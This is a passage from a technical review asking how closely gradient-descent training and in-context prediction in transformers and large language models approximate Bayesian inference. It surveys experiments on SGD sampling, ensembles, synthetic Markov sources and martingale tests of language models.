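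ε = 2S / (NC)

A larger learning rate spreads the weight too widely, and a smaller one keeps it too close to the minimum. With many weights, a single learning rate can match the posterior only on average. Mandt and colleagues prove that a suitable matrix of step sizes, proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance, would match it exactly. In their tests on a linear regression predicting wine quality, the spread of the weights was close to the theory's prediction.

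The theory makes four assumptions: the noise is Gaussian, its covariance is constant, the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and the loss curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl. The last assumption fails for neural networks, because their loss is flat along directions like the arms of the cross. Developers also shrink the learning rate towards the end of training, which stops the bouncing that is supposed to produce the samples.

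Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, do not assume a bowl-shaped loss and instead model SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, with reasonable training settings, the weights locally come to follow a *tempered* posterior, restricted to the weights that SGD can reach. Tempering raises the likelihood to a power, as though there were more or fewer observations. Their experiments support the correspondence across several models and data sets, but the restriction to reachable weights is a major limitation, because a full posterior has to weigh distant solutions against each other. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes a related difficulty. Training with noise forever and then turning the noise down gives the Bayesian limit, but turning the noise off first can leave the weights stuck elsewhere.

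Even a perfect sampler would not be a Bayesian predictor if the developer kept only one sample, because Bayesian prediction averages over the posterior. For the coin that has landed heads twice, averaging gives a forecast of 0.75, with an expected log loss of 0.81 bits on the next toss. Forecasting with a single bias drawn at random from the posterior raises the expected loss to 1.02 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit from ignoring the data and saying 0.5.

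### Comparing many training runs with the posterior

Different settings of the weights can give the same answers, so one can compare gradient descent with Bayesian updating by looking at the answers instead of the weights. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained small networks up to a million times from different random starting points and counted how often each pattern of answers appeared. In their main experiment, the network learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using 10,000 images. They stopped each run when the network classified all of these correctly, then recorded its labels for 100 new images, which can be labelled in about 10^30 ways.

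They compared these results with the Bayesian posterior, the distribution one would get by choosing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit the training images. Almost no random network fits them, so they used an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks, and sampled a million patterns from that as well. The two samples had 913 patterns in common, which made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The average error on new images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for Bayes. SGD and Bayes also matched reasonably well for a network that classified film reviews.

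Mingard and colleagues explain this by volume in weight space. Some patterns occupy many orders of magnitude more volume than others, so gradient descent is likely to reach them from almost any starting point. If so, the match should weaken when the volumes are more equal, and it did when they randomised 20% of the training labels. The error was then 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.80% for the Bayesian sample. The patterns that both produced still accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of the trained networks'. Batch size also affected the error, although it plays no part in Bayes' rule. In one set of runs with the Adam optimiser, the error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% when the batch size went from 32 to 512.

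A correlation like this does not establish whether the prior affects what SGD learns. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* by changing the prior. Their networks learned rules that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 seven-bit strings, and were trained on 64 of them. Random weights with a small spread make each simple rule far more probable than each complex one, and a larger spread weakens this bias. Networks that started with the larger spread did much worse on simple targets, and networks with either spread did badly on very complex ones. Multiplying the measured prior by an approximate likelihood predicted the main trends in how complex the learned rules were. This is better evidence than the correlation because changing the prior changed SGD's results in the expected direction.

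*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) connects the speed of training with the *marginal likelihood*. This is P(D), the denominator in Bayes' rule, which statisticians use to compare whole models. By the chain rule, its negative logarithm is the sum of the losses on each observation when each is predicted from the earlier ones. For the tosses 1, 1, 0, the uniform-prior forecaster has losses of 1, 0.58 and 2 bits, or 3.58 in total. A model with the probability fixed at 1/2 has a total loss of 3 bits, so its marginal likelihood on these data is higher. When the losses are plotted as a curve, their total is the area under it, and a model that learns quickly has a smaller area.

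Earlier researchers showed that training linear models from random starting points can produce exact samples from the posterior, and He and colleagues extended this result to infinitely wide networks. Lyle and colleagues use these results to show that the training losses give a valid lower bound on the log marginal likelihood in both cases. For ordinary networks they offer only a conjecture, supported by the finding that the sum of the training losses predicted final test accuracy. A language model's losses during a single pass through its text have the same form, since each batch is new when the model predicts it. The sum of these losses would equal the negative log marginal likelihood if the updates were Bayesian, but the sum alone can't establish that they are.

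None of these studies trained a language model of a useful size. Training a model to classify images until it makes no errors is also rather different from training it to predict text, which nobody could do perfectly.

### One pass over fresh text

Aitchison (2024, *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*) argues that the comparison between gradient descent and Bayesian updating matters less for language models because they often see each piece of text only once. A network trained repeatedly on a small data set can reduce its training loss by becoming certain of every answer it has seen. Bayesian averaging guards against this by minimising the expected loss on new data, given what can be inferred from the training data about their source. But if every batch is fresh, the training loss on that batch is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data. Ordinary training therefore optimises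 the same quantity as Bayesian inference, and Aitchison sees no reason to expect an explicitly Bayesian method to improve calibration or reduce overfitting.

Calibration means that events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. Aitchison reports no experiments but cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated before its later training stages. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tried to correct the calibration of 45 saved versions of public language models and improved the log loss by less than 0.34%, which suggests that the models were already well calibrated.

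The weakness of the argument is that two methods can have the same objective and still be at different distances from it when the data run out. In the coin example, suppose the bias is drawn from the uniform prior and each of 100 tosses is used once, so every gradient of the squared error is unbiased. With a constant step of 1/3, the typical error in the final estimate (the root mean square) is 0.18, because the estimate depends too heavily on the latest tosses. With a step of 0.01, the error is 0.11, because the estimate has not yet moved far enough from 0.5. With the Bayesian rule, it is 0.04. Aitchison's condition that the learning rate be sufficiently small guarantees where training eventually ends up, but a small learning rate also slows training.

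If one trained network had already learned everything there was to learn from the data, averaging it with others would not improve its predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the improvement by averaging the log-probabilities of language models that differed in their random starting points or, in some groups, in their training recipes. On web text from August 2026, the ensemble's loss was lower than the average member's, and the gap measures how much the members disagree. This disagreement shrank slowly as the models grew, by 17% to 37% for each tenfold increase in parameters according to the fitted power laws.

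In the small character-level models where Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could test the effect of more data, disagreement between networks trained from different random starts hardly changed once training had gone beyond 25 bytes of text per parameter. In a regular model, ten times as much data would cut the variance of the posterior to a tenth, so more data do not seem to reduce the differences between networks as the textbook result predicts. However, an ensemble from different random starts is only a stand-in for the posterior, and its members can share errors that their disagreement doesn't measure.

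Aitchison's advice mostly holds in practice. Most of the ensembles in the study had a higher loss than a single larger model on the same budget, although the difference generally narrowed with scale. The results give less support to the idea of sampling around one solution. Models that shared the first half of their training and then saw the remaining data in different orders disagreed an estimated 63% less than fully independent runs, and models that shared the first 90% disagreed about 82% less. Moving around one minimum late in training would therefore miss most of the variety that separate runs produce.

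Facts that appear once or twice in the training text are a harder test of the one-pass argument. Suppose the text gives a minor poet's birthday once, and a Bayesian reader has learned from other biographies that such statements are right 90% of the time, with the mistakes spread evenly over the other 364 dates. After one reading, the reader believes the stated date with probability 0.9, and predicts with probability 0.81 that the next text to give the poet's birthday will give the same date. After a second, independent statement of that date, the probability that it is correct rises above 0.999, and the probability that the next text will repeat it rises to 0.9.

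A single gradient step won't necessarily produce these figures. How far it moves the forecast depends on the current learning rate, and later updates to the same weights may undo the change. The network may then give the date too little probability, or give a different date too much. Because the birthday occurs once among trillions of tokens, either mistake has almost no effect on the average loss, and Aitchison's argument covers only the average loss. Good average calibration doesn't rule out these mistakes either because, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, a forecaster that ignores the context and always uses the overall frequencies of words is perfectly calibrated.

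Averaging over weights could help here if separately trained networks had predicted different dates, since the average would then spread its probability among those dates. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that as models get larger, disagreement shrinks more slowly on tokens that are hard to predict. But a token can be hard to predict because the fact was rare or because the writer had many good words to choose from, and more evidence would remove only the first kind of difficulty. A proper test would insert facts into the training text a known number of times and compare a single network's predictions with an ensemble's.

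### When the data run out

The one-pass argument explicitly excludes repeated data, but developers may soon have to repeat more data because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained language models for many passes over the same 10 to 100 million tokens. The loss on new text was lowest after about 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Averaging several models reduced the rise. For the same computing budget, four averaged models had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than one model twice as wide.

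*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar advantage from averaging the forecasts of an ensemble of networks when the data are fixed and computing power is unlimited. With *distillation*, which trains one network to imitate the forecasts of others, a student network an eighth of the size of the ensemble kept 83% of the benefit. A single setting of the weights can therefore achieve much of what averaging does, so ordinary training falls short partly because it finds a worse setting.

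When a model has enough parameters, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. A Bayesian would average over them in proportion to the prior, whereas gradient descent moves toward a particular one. Thrampoulidis examined which one in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024). To make the problem solvable, he fixed the network's internal representation of each context and trained only the last layer, which turns that representation into scores for the tokens.

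Suppose the words "She is excellent at her role as a" occur four times in the training text, followed three times by "doctor" and once by "lawyer". Gradient descent makes the difference between the scores of "doctor" and "lawyer" approach the logarithm of 3, so that their probabilities match the observed frequencies of 75% and 25%. It also pushes the scores of all other words down without limit, so the probability of "reviewer" tends to zero because it never followed this phrase in training. A Bayesian who considered only these three words and started from a uniform prior over their probabilities would give "doctor" a probability of 4/7, "lawyer" 2/7 and "reviewer" 1/7.

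As the probabilities of the words that didn't occur fall, the weights grow in the direction that separates those words from the ones that did by the widest margin. This direction also affects the predictions for new contexts. It acts a little like a prior, in that it favors some solutions over others before there is any new evidence, but gradient descent follows it to a single solution without weighting the alternatives.

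Thrampoulidis proves that training makes a model's predictions match the observed next-token frequencies when the internal representation has more dimensions than there are distinct contexts. A language model's training text has vastly more contexts than the model has dimensions, and nearly all the long ones occur only once. Matching the observed frequencies in those contexts would mean predicting the one token that followed with complete certainty. A model that makes a single pass over the text stays well short of that certainty. Because it uses the same weights for many contexts, what it learns from one also affects its predictions in the others.

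## How close small transformers come to the Bayesian predictor in context

A trained network may make Bayesian predictions in context, regardless of how gradient descent changed its weights. Researchers cannot check this exactly on ordinary text because they cannot write down the family of sources behind human writing or the prior over them. Instead, they choose a family of artificial sources and a prior over them, draw new source parameters from the prior for each training sequence, and train a network to predict the next token. They then freeze the weights, calculate the exact Bayesian forecasts for new sequences, and measure how far the network's forecasts are from them.

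Researchers studied this partly to explain how a language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treated the training text as a mixture of *hidden Markov models*, sources with an internal state that changes at random and emits a token at each step. Each source stands for a concept, and a good predictor has to infer the concept behind a prompt to continue it. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the result depends on assumptions about how easy the concepts are to tell apart, and that it has not been proved for arbitrary prompts in natural language.

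Statisticians had a more practical motive. Exact Bayesian calculations are often slow, so Müller and colleagues built prior-data fitted networks as a fast substitute. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) reports that the 95% intervals from these networks were virtually indistinguishable from the exact ones on a regression problem with a known answer. Researchers in *meta-learning*, which trains a network on many tasks so that it can adapt to new ones, made the same comparison. Ortega and colleagues supplied the theory, and *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) tested it on sources where the number of earlier tokens that affect the next one varies. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, reached the loss of a standard Bayesian mixture for such sources.

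### Sources with shared structure

In most of these earlier experiments on sequences, a predictor could learn about each context separately. Feder and Urbanke built sources in which observations in one context are also evidence about others, as they are in language.

The simplest source was the pair of coins from the earlier example. Learning the right prior saved a transformer 2.293 bits over 256 predictions and saved the exact Bayesian predictor 2.290 bits.

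In the other sources, the next token depends only on the current one. A table gives the probabilities, with a row for each possible current token. Every sequence has a new table, which the network has to estimate as it reads. In the *product source*, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair, such as one of eight colours and one of eight shapes. The colour and the shape change independently, each with its own smaller table. A predictor that uses this independence has 112 free probabilities to estimate, while one that treats the tokens as 64 unrelated symbols has 4,032.

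A harder version has 16 tokens, one for each combination of two colours and eight shapes, and the code that assigns combinations to tokens changes with every sequence. The Bayesian predictor averages over all 259,459,200 codes that differ by more than a renaming of the colours or shapes. A network could not list them all, so it must find a shortcut.

In the *shared-base source*, all the rows are distorted versions of one list of token frequencies, in which a few tokens are common and most are rare. A reader who has never seen what follows a particular token can therefore still guess a common token. Feder and Urbanke also used a control source with no such list, and a mixture of three families in which the network had to infer the family as well.

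Two-layer networks came close to the Bayesian predictor whenever the structure was visible in the tokens. With colours and shapes in a fixed code, their gap to the Bayesian predictor was at most 0.009 bits per token after 1,024 tokens. With the changing code, their regret at that point was 0.143 bits in one training run and 0.134 in another, compared with 0.038 for the Bayesian predictor. This was slightly worse than the 0.124 bits for a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs and treated the tokens as 16 unrelated symbols. Eight-layer networks reached 0.040 bits in both runs.

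These figures do not show that depth alone made the difference, because the eight-layer networks were also four times as wide and trained on four times as many sequences. More training alone did little for the small networks. Quadrupling it reduced the gap to Bayes from 0.105 to 0.091 bits in the first run, whereas doubling it cut the eight-layer network's gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits. Chance also affected the results, since two four-layer networks with the same design and amount of training ended with gaps of 0.069 and 0.019 bits. A network large enough in principle to match the Bayesian predictor closely was therefore not guaranteed to do so.

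Even the best networks matched the Bayesian predictor less closely in the middle of a sequence. After 256 tokens, the eight-layer networks' gap was between 0.022 and 0.025 bits, about ten times as large as at the end. At the start of a sequence the Bayesian forecast is close to the prior, and by the end the posterior has nearly settled on one code. In between, the forecast averages over many codes that are still plausible, and this averaging is presumably the hardest part to imitate.

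### A Bayesian with the wrong family

A network could match the Bayesian predictor on typical sequences without having learned the family they come from. Feder and Urbanke therefore also tested trained networks on sequences that break the rules the training sequences followed. A Bayesian predictor that assumes the wrong family makes a particular kind of error, whose size one can calculate in advance.

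Suppose there are only two colours and two shapes. In one sequence the colour is always red, and a fair coin decides whether the next shape is a circle or a square, so the best possible loss is 1 bit per token. If the labels for "red square" and "blue square" are swapped, the sequence becomes red circles and blue squares in random order. Each colour then follows each colour half the time, and the same goes for the shapes. A reader who is certain that colour and shape are independent therefore gives all four combinations a probability of 1/4, including the two that never appear. The reader's loss is 2 bits per token, however long the sequence, because separate tables for colours and shapes can't express that the two go together.

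Feder and Urbanke did the same with 64 tokens and randomly scrambled labels. The permanent extra loss is the uncertainty about the next colour given the current colour, plus the same quantity for shape, minus the uncertainty about the next pair given the current pair. In the example, this is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. For one set of test sources, the formula gave 2.237 bits, which is the limit for an infinitely long sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor's regret was 2.299 bits and the two-layer transformer's was 2.309. The network had kept the assumption of independence even though it now added more than two bits of loss per token. The gap between the transformer and the Bayesian predictor was much larger early on, at 0.209 bits after 32 tokens, and networks with four layers reduced this to about 0.062.

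Another test replaced the colour table, or both the colour and shape tables, after 256 tokens. The Bayesian predictor treats the tables as fixed, so it keeps counting the old observations and adapts slowly. Because colour and shape contribute separately to the regret, replacing both tables should add twice as much as replacing one. Replacing one table added about 0.173 bits to the transformer's regret after 1,024 tokens, and replacing both added 0.350 bits, close to the predicted 0.345.

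The doubling is limited evidence that the transformer is Bayesian, because any predictor that treats the two coordinates separately and in the same way would show it. The predicted value of 0.345 also comes from the transformer's result with one new table. The total regret with both tables replaced is more informative, since a non-Bayesian rule could easily have produced a different value. It was 0.416 bits for the transformer and 0.417 for the Bayesian predictor.

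The remaining tests used sequences from the training family. When a token first appears in a shared-base sequence, nothing has followed it yet, but a predictor can use the other rows to estimate which tokens are common. In the control source, the other rows provide no useful information, and the transformer gave all 64 tokens almost equal probability. In one control condition, a rule that counted tokens had a loss 0.337 bits higher than a uniform forecast because it treated chance differences in frequency as real.

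Feder and Urbanke also measured the value of copying, or raising the probability of whatever followed the current token last time. They trained a second network on the same sequences with the tokens shuffled, so that it could learn frequencies but not order. When all the rows were identical, order carried no information, and modeling it slightly increased the loss for both the transformer and the Bayesian predictor. When the rows differed, the network trained on ordered sequences had an advantage of almost exactly the predicted size.

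| Quantity (bits) | Bayesian predictor | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by the two-coin prior over 256 predictions | 2.290 | 2.293 |
| Regret with scrambled labels, after 1,024 tokens | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Regret with both tables replaced, after 1,024 tokens | 0.417 | 0.416 |
| Saved over a uniform forecast when a token is new, after 64 tokens | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| Gained from the order of the tokens, after 64 tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

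### How attention could gather the evidence

In a transformer, *attention* compares the current position with earlier ones and takes a weighted average of information from those that match. *Feed-forward layers* then transform the result at each position separately. Feder and Urbanke suggest that this two-step structure suits Bayesian prediction, because a Bayesian forecast can also be made in two steps, first collecting sufficient statistics and then turning them into probabilities.

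The sufficient statistics for a coin are the numbers of heads and tails, whether the prior is uniform or limited to two biases. The prior affects only the function that turns these counts into a forecast, so the network has to learn the prior as part of that function. For a transition table whose rows are unrelated, attention can find the earlier occurrences of the current token and average over what came next. Suppose the current token has appeared five times before, and one particular token followed it three times. With 64 possible tokens and a uniform prior on each row, the Bayesian forecast for that follower is (3 + 1) / (5 + 64), or about 0.058, although its observed frequency is 0.6. Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found attention heads that estimate such frequencies in trained networks.

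The changing code requires more steps. A network would first have to record what follows each of the 16 tokens, then compare these records to find out which tokens share a colour or a shape, and then make a forecast. This could explain why extra layers helped. But Feder and Urbanke measured only the networks' forecasts and present the mechanism as a hypothesis.

Kang and colleagues prove that a transformer can approximate the Bayesian predictor in context for a regression problem, estimating an unknown curve from noisy measurements. In their construction, each attention layer compares the current estimate with the measurements, adds a fraction of the errors and shrinks the estimate a little towards the prior. Suppose the prior at one point has mean 0 and variance 1, and a measurement there, with noise variance 1, gives a value of 2. The posterior mean is then 1. With a step size of 0.25,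 successive layers produce 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, halving the distance to the posterior mean each time. A parallel calculation produces the variance, and a final feed-forward network converts the mean and variance into probabilities for a set of intervals. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Kang and colleagues also trained transformers in the ordinary way and found that forecasts became more accurate with more attention layers, as the theory predicts.

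Agarwal and colleagues have looked most directly inside such networks. One of their tasks uses a secret rule that pairs each of 20 symbols with a different partner. Once 12 pairs have been shown, eight partners remain, so the Bayesian predictor gives each a probability of 1/8 when a new symbol appears, an uncertainty of 3 bits. A transformer with 2.7 million weights matched the correct uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average. Two different forecasts can be equally uncertain, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the probabilities themselves and found a KL divergence of about 0.001 bits for new symbols.

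In the first layer of this network, the vectors that attention uses to identify different symbols were closer to perpendicular than random vectors would be, which makes the symbols easier to tell apart. Deeper layers focused attention more and more narrowly on the candidates that the evidence had not ruled out. The feed-forward layers produced most of the improvement in how well a simple readout could recover the correct uncertainty. These results fit the division of labour that Feder and Urbanke propose. Removing any single layer increased the error more than tenfold, so the calculation seems to be spread across all the layers.

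### Which networks fail

Agarwal and colleagues gave the same tasks to other kinds of network. The LSTM and the newer Mamba both read one token at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size, but what Mamba keeps in memory depends more on the input. A plain feed-forward network received all the earlier tokens at once, with no attention and no memory. Besides the secret rule, the tasks included a hidden Markov model and a memory test in which the network had to recall the partner of any of 16 stored cues.

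| Network | Secret rule (average error, bits) | Hidden Markov model (average error, bits) | Memory test (correct answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Plain feed-forward | 1.85 | 0.40 | about chance |

The LSTM succeeded only with the secret rule, where the network only has to keep a list of the partners already used. In a hidden Markov model, the hidden state may change at every step, so a predictor has to update its probabilities to account for both that possible change and the latest observation. In the memory test, the network has to store every pair because the cue it must answer comes only at the end.

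Agarwal and colleagues conclude from this pattern that the transformer is the minimal architecture with every ability that Bayesian inference needs, but the results do not support so strong a claim. Mamba beat the transformer on the hidden Markov model and was nearly perfect on the memory test, although it needed more training. Another transformer of almost the same size, which they had tuned for the hidden Markov task, had an error of 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller than that of the transformer in the table. The details of training can therefore matter far more than the choice between Mamba and a transformer. LSTMs succeeded in experiments by Grau-Moya and colleagues, which suggests that their failures here are not general. Agarwal and colleagues accept that initializing or tuning the networks differently might narrow the gaps.

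The hidden Markov task is also easier than it sounds, because each sequence begins with a description of the source's probabilities. The network has to track the hidden state but does not have to learn those probabilities, whereas Feder and Urbanke's networks had to estimate their tables from the tokens alone.

A transformer can come close to the Bayesian predictor on sequences of the length used in training and still fail on longer ones. In one variation, Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer with attention switched off in its top two layers. Its average error was under 0.002 bits on sequences of 20 observations, the training length, but 1.79 bits on sequences of 50. The full network was also almost perfectly Bayesian at the training length, and it had learned a rule that carried over to longer sequences, with an average error of 0.029 bits at 50 observations.

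### Memorised tasks and the wider family

In Feder and Urbanke's experiments, every training sequence had fresh parameters, so memorising particular sources would not have helped. If the training data instead reuse a fixed list of sources, a network could plausibly learn a prior over only those sources or a prior over the wider family they came from.

Suppose a designer draws three biases between 0 and 1 at random, gets 0.15, 0.4 and 0.9, and trains a network only on coins with these biases. The predictor with the lowest training loss is a Bayesian one whose prior covers only these three biases. Given a new coin with a bias of 0.6, it will eventually settle on 0.4, the closest of the three. A predictor with a uniform prior has a slightly higher training loss but will learn the new coin's bias correctly.

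Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment of this kind with linear regression in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*. According to Feder and Urbanke's summary, the number of different training tasks determines whether a network behaves like a Bayesian with a prior over the finite list of training tasks or like one with a continuous prior. With few tasks, the network performs well on those it has memorised and badly on new ones. Once the number of training tasks passes a threshold, the network handles new tasks too.

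"Non-Bayesian" in the title is relative to the training data. Past the threshold, the network is no longer the best predictor for the tasks it trained on, but it closely resembles a Bayesian predictor with a broader prior. This is probably because memorising the list helps less as the list grows. With thousands of coins, the biases would cover the range from 0 to 1 so densely that a prior limited to those coins and the broader prior would give nearly the same forecasts for short runs, while the network would have to store far more to distinguish them. If so, a network's prior depends on what it can easily represent and learn, as well as on how often each source appeared.

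How close a transformer comes to the Bayesian predictor can also depend on when training stops. In *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024) found that capable transformers track the Bayesian predictor on single families of functions and on mixtures of families. But they also saw some networks handle new functions well partway through training and later revert to the functions in the training set. This agrees with the finding in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that general strategies tend to come first and closer fits to the training data later. The theorem about the lowest possible loss describes only the end point, where the network has fitted the training functions. Stopping earlier would give a network that is less Bayesian by that standard but more useful on new tasks.

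### Evidence that fits no hypothesis

Bayes' rule can make forecasts worse when the true source is missing from the prior, as with the fair coin given to the two-coin predictor. *A Research Question*, an undated research note, asks what a trained network would do in such a case. In its example, a network is trained on sequences in which one of two tokens makes up either a third or two thirds of the total, then tested on a balanced sequence. A Bayesian would forecast this sequence better by keeping the original equal weights, and so continuing to forecast 1/2, than by updating. According to the note, long balanced sequences are very improbable under the training distribution, so training hardly constrains what a network does with them.

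Feder and Urbanke's network trained on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 did not match the Bayesian predictor on coins that behaved differently. On a coin with a bias of 0.4, the network's regret after 256 tosses was 0.130 bits, compared with 0.151 for the Bayesian predictor, which had settled on 0.2. The gap was wider when a coin's bias changed from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four and each tail divides them by four, so at the time of the change the odds against that coin are typically around 4^77 to 1. The Bayesian predictor needs roughly another 128 tosses to return to even odds. The network changed its forecasts sooner, and 100 tosses after the change its regret was 0.174 bits lower than the Bayesian predictor's, although by toss 256 it was slightly higher.

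The network trained on all biases stayed within 0.009 bits of its own Bayesian predictor on the same sequences. The difference probably comes from which counts appeared in each network's training. In 256 tosses, a 0.2 coin lands heads about 51 times, with a standard deviation of 6.4. A 0.4 coin lands heads about 102 times, eight standard deviations higher, so such a count almost certainly never appeared in the two-coin network's training, whereas no count is unusual under the uniform prior. This would also explain the result with scrambled labels, because scrambling creates links between colour and shape, but a network that keeps separate counts for each would still be working with counts like those in its training. If this is right, a trained network follows Bayes' rule on sequences from outside its training family as long as the statistics it relies on stay within the range that training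 covered. Outside that range, its predictions can be almost anything.

Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) report a similar departure in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour in Compositional Tasks*. In small-scale experiments, their transformers were less prone than Bayesian inference to collapse onto a single component of the training mixture. They compare this with tempering, which here would mean giving each observation less weight than Bayes' rule does. This can help when no component is right, as with the balanced sequence. It also means that a prior inferred from a network's forecasts on such prompts would differ from one inferred from ordinary prompts.

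Ujváry and colleagues also found that transformers can generalise by combining parts in cases where the Bayesian posterior is undefined. This would happen in the dialect example if, contrary to the earlier figures, people from Leeds never said "wee" and people from Glasgow never said "nowt". A stranger's use of both words would then have probability zero under either hypothesis, and Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. Tempering, which gives the evidence less weight, wouldn't help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. A human listener would guess that the stranger had lived in both places and expect a mixture of the two dialects. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no generalised form of Bayesian inference based only on the training data can account for how transformers generalise in such cases.

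The words "based only on the training data" matter because a defender of the Bayesian account could always add a hypothesis about people who have lived in both towns. If no such person appeared in training, the frequencies in the data would give that hypothesis no weight. Its weight would have to come from the network's architecture or from how gradient descent works, and nobody can determine that part of the prior from the training data.

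## Whether large language models predict like Bayesians on real text

Researchers don't know the sources or the prior behind ordinary text, so they test large language models for properties that a Bayesian predictor must have whatever its prior. A model that lacks such a property is not Bayesian in the sense tested, but one that has it might not be Bayesian either.

### The martingale test

After two heads, the coin forecaster with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.75. Its forecast for the fourth toss will be 0.8 if the third is heads and 0.6 if the third is tails. Weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities for the third toss, the average next forecast is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, the same as the current one. A sequence of forecasts in which the expected next forecast always equals the current one is a *martingale*. Someone who also forecasts 0.75 but would move to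 0.9 after heads and 0.6 after tails has an average next forecast of 0.825. Before seeing either toss, this person gives the fourth a higher chance of heads than the third, although nothing distinguishes the two.

The same equality holds for tosses further ahead. One can therefore test a language model by showing it some tosses, letting it generate more, adding each one to the context, and checking whether the share of heads drifts. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a drug trial to explain why this matters. A company has results for 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to generate results for the other 50. If the generated results change the forecast on average, the model has treated its own output as evidence.

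Falck and colleagues ran three experiments, using coin flips, numbers drawn from bell-shaped distributions, and invented medical records written in words. They tested Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They checked whether the average generated value stayed constant. They also checked whether a generated value was as closely related to distant values as to nearby ones, which it should be if all of them reflect one hidden parameter. They compared the results with the range that a reference Bayesian model produced.

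In the coin experiment, each model was given 50 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. When the models generated 25 more, most stayed within the Bayesian range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. When they generated 100 more, they left that range more often. With 100 numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference under other settings. In the medical records, 70% of patients with a symptom had the disease, as did 30% of those without it. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were given this test, and both failed.

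A further test measured how fast the models' uncertainty about a fair coin shrank as the prompt grew longer. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 were closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

That conclusion is right about exact Bayesian inference on data whose order doesn't matter, but it does not settle the question for text. A string of zeros and ones on the web might be a repeating pattern or part of a computer file. Unless the prompt ruled out those possibilities, a Bayesian predictor whose prior included them would not treat all positions alike, so it could fail the test. Small lapses also accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from the coin-tossing task at each step, it will depart at least once in about 22% of runs of 25 tosses and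 63% of runs of 100. Falck and colleagues recognised this problem and used short runs for most of their checks.

Passing the test doesn't prove much either. The rule that always corrects its estimate by a third of the error gives heads a probability of 0.778 after two heads. After the next toss, its forecast becomes 0.852 if the coin lands heads or 0.519 if it lands tails. Weighted by the probabilities the rule gave those two outcomes, these forecasts average 0.778, so the rule passes even though it gives recent tosses too much weight.

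In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary use. They had an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. The average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. When the prompt already contained five answers the model had given independently, most of the drift disappeared. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for a martingale but doesn't establish one. Copying a randomly chosen earlier answer each time would also keep the average stable, so the later stability could have little to do with inference.

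*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to models that reason in words before answering. A Bayesian who expects to raise a probability after reflection should already have raised it, so the starting probability should not predict the change. The paper's score measures how much the change varies with the starting probability. A score of 0.1 means that a starting probability of 0.8 moves upwards by 0.05 more, on average, than one of 0.3. On the study's questions about future events, contested opinions and the acceptance of academic papers, models commonly moved further in the direction they already leaned.

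Where the correct answers were known, higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts. This points to a real fault rather than a harmless effect of overly cautious first answers. But the measurement is indirect, because a second language model read the reasoning and assigned the probabilities.

### What the order of the examples costs

A Bayesian who knows that the order of some examples is irrelevant makes the same forecast for every order, but language models' forecasts often change with the order. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that this order dependence rules out exact Bayesian inference and ask how much it adds to the log loss.

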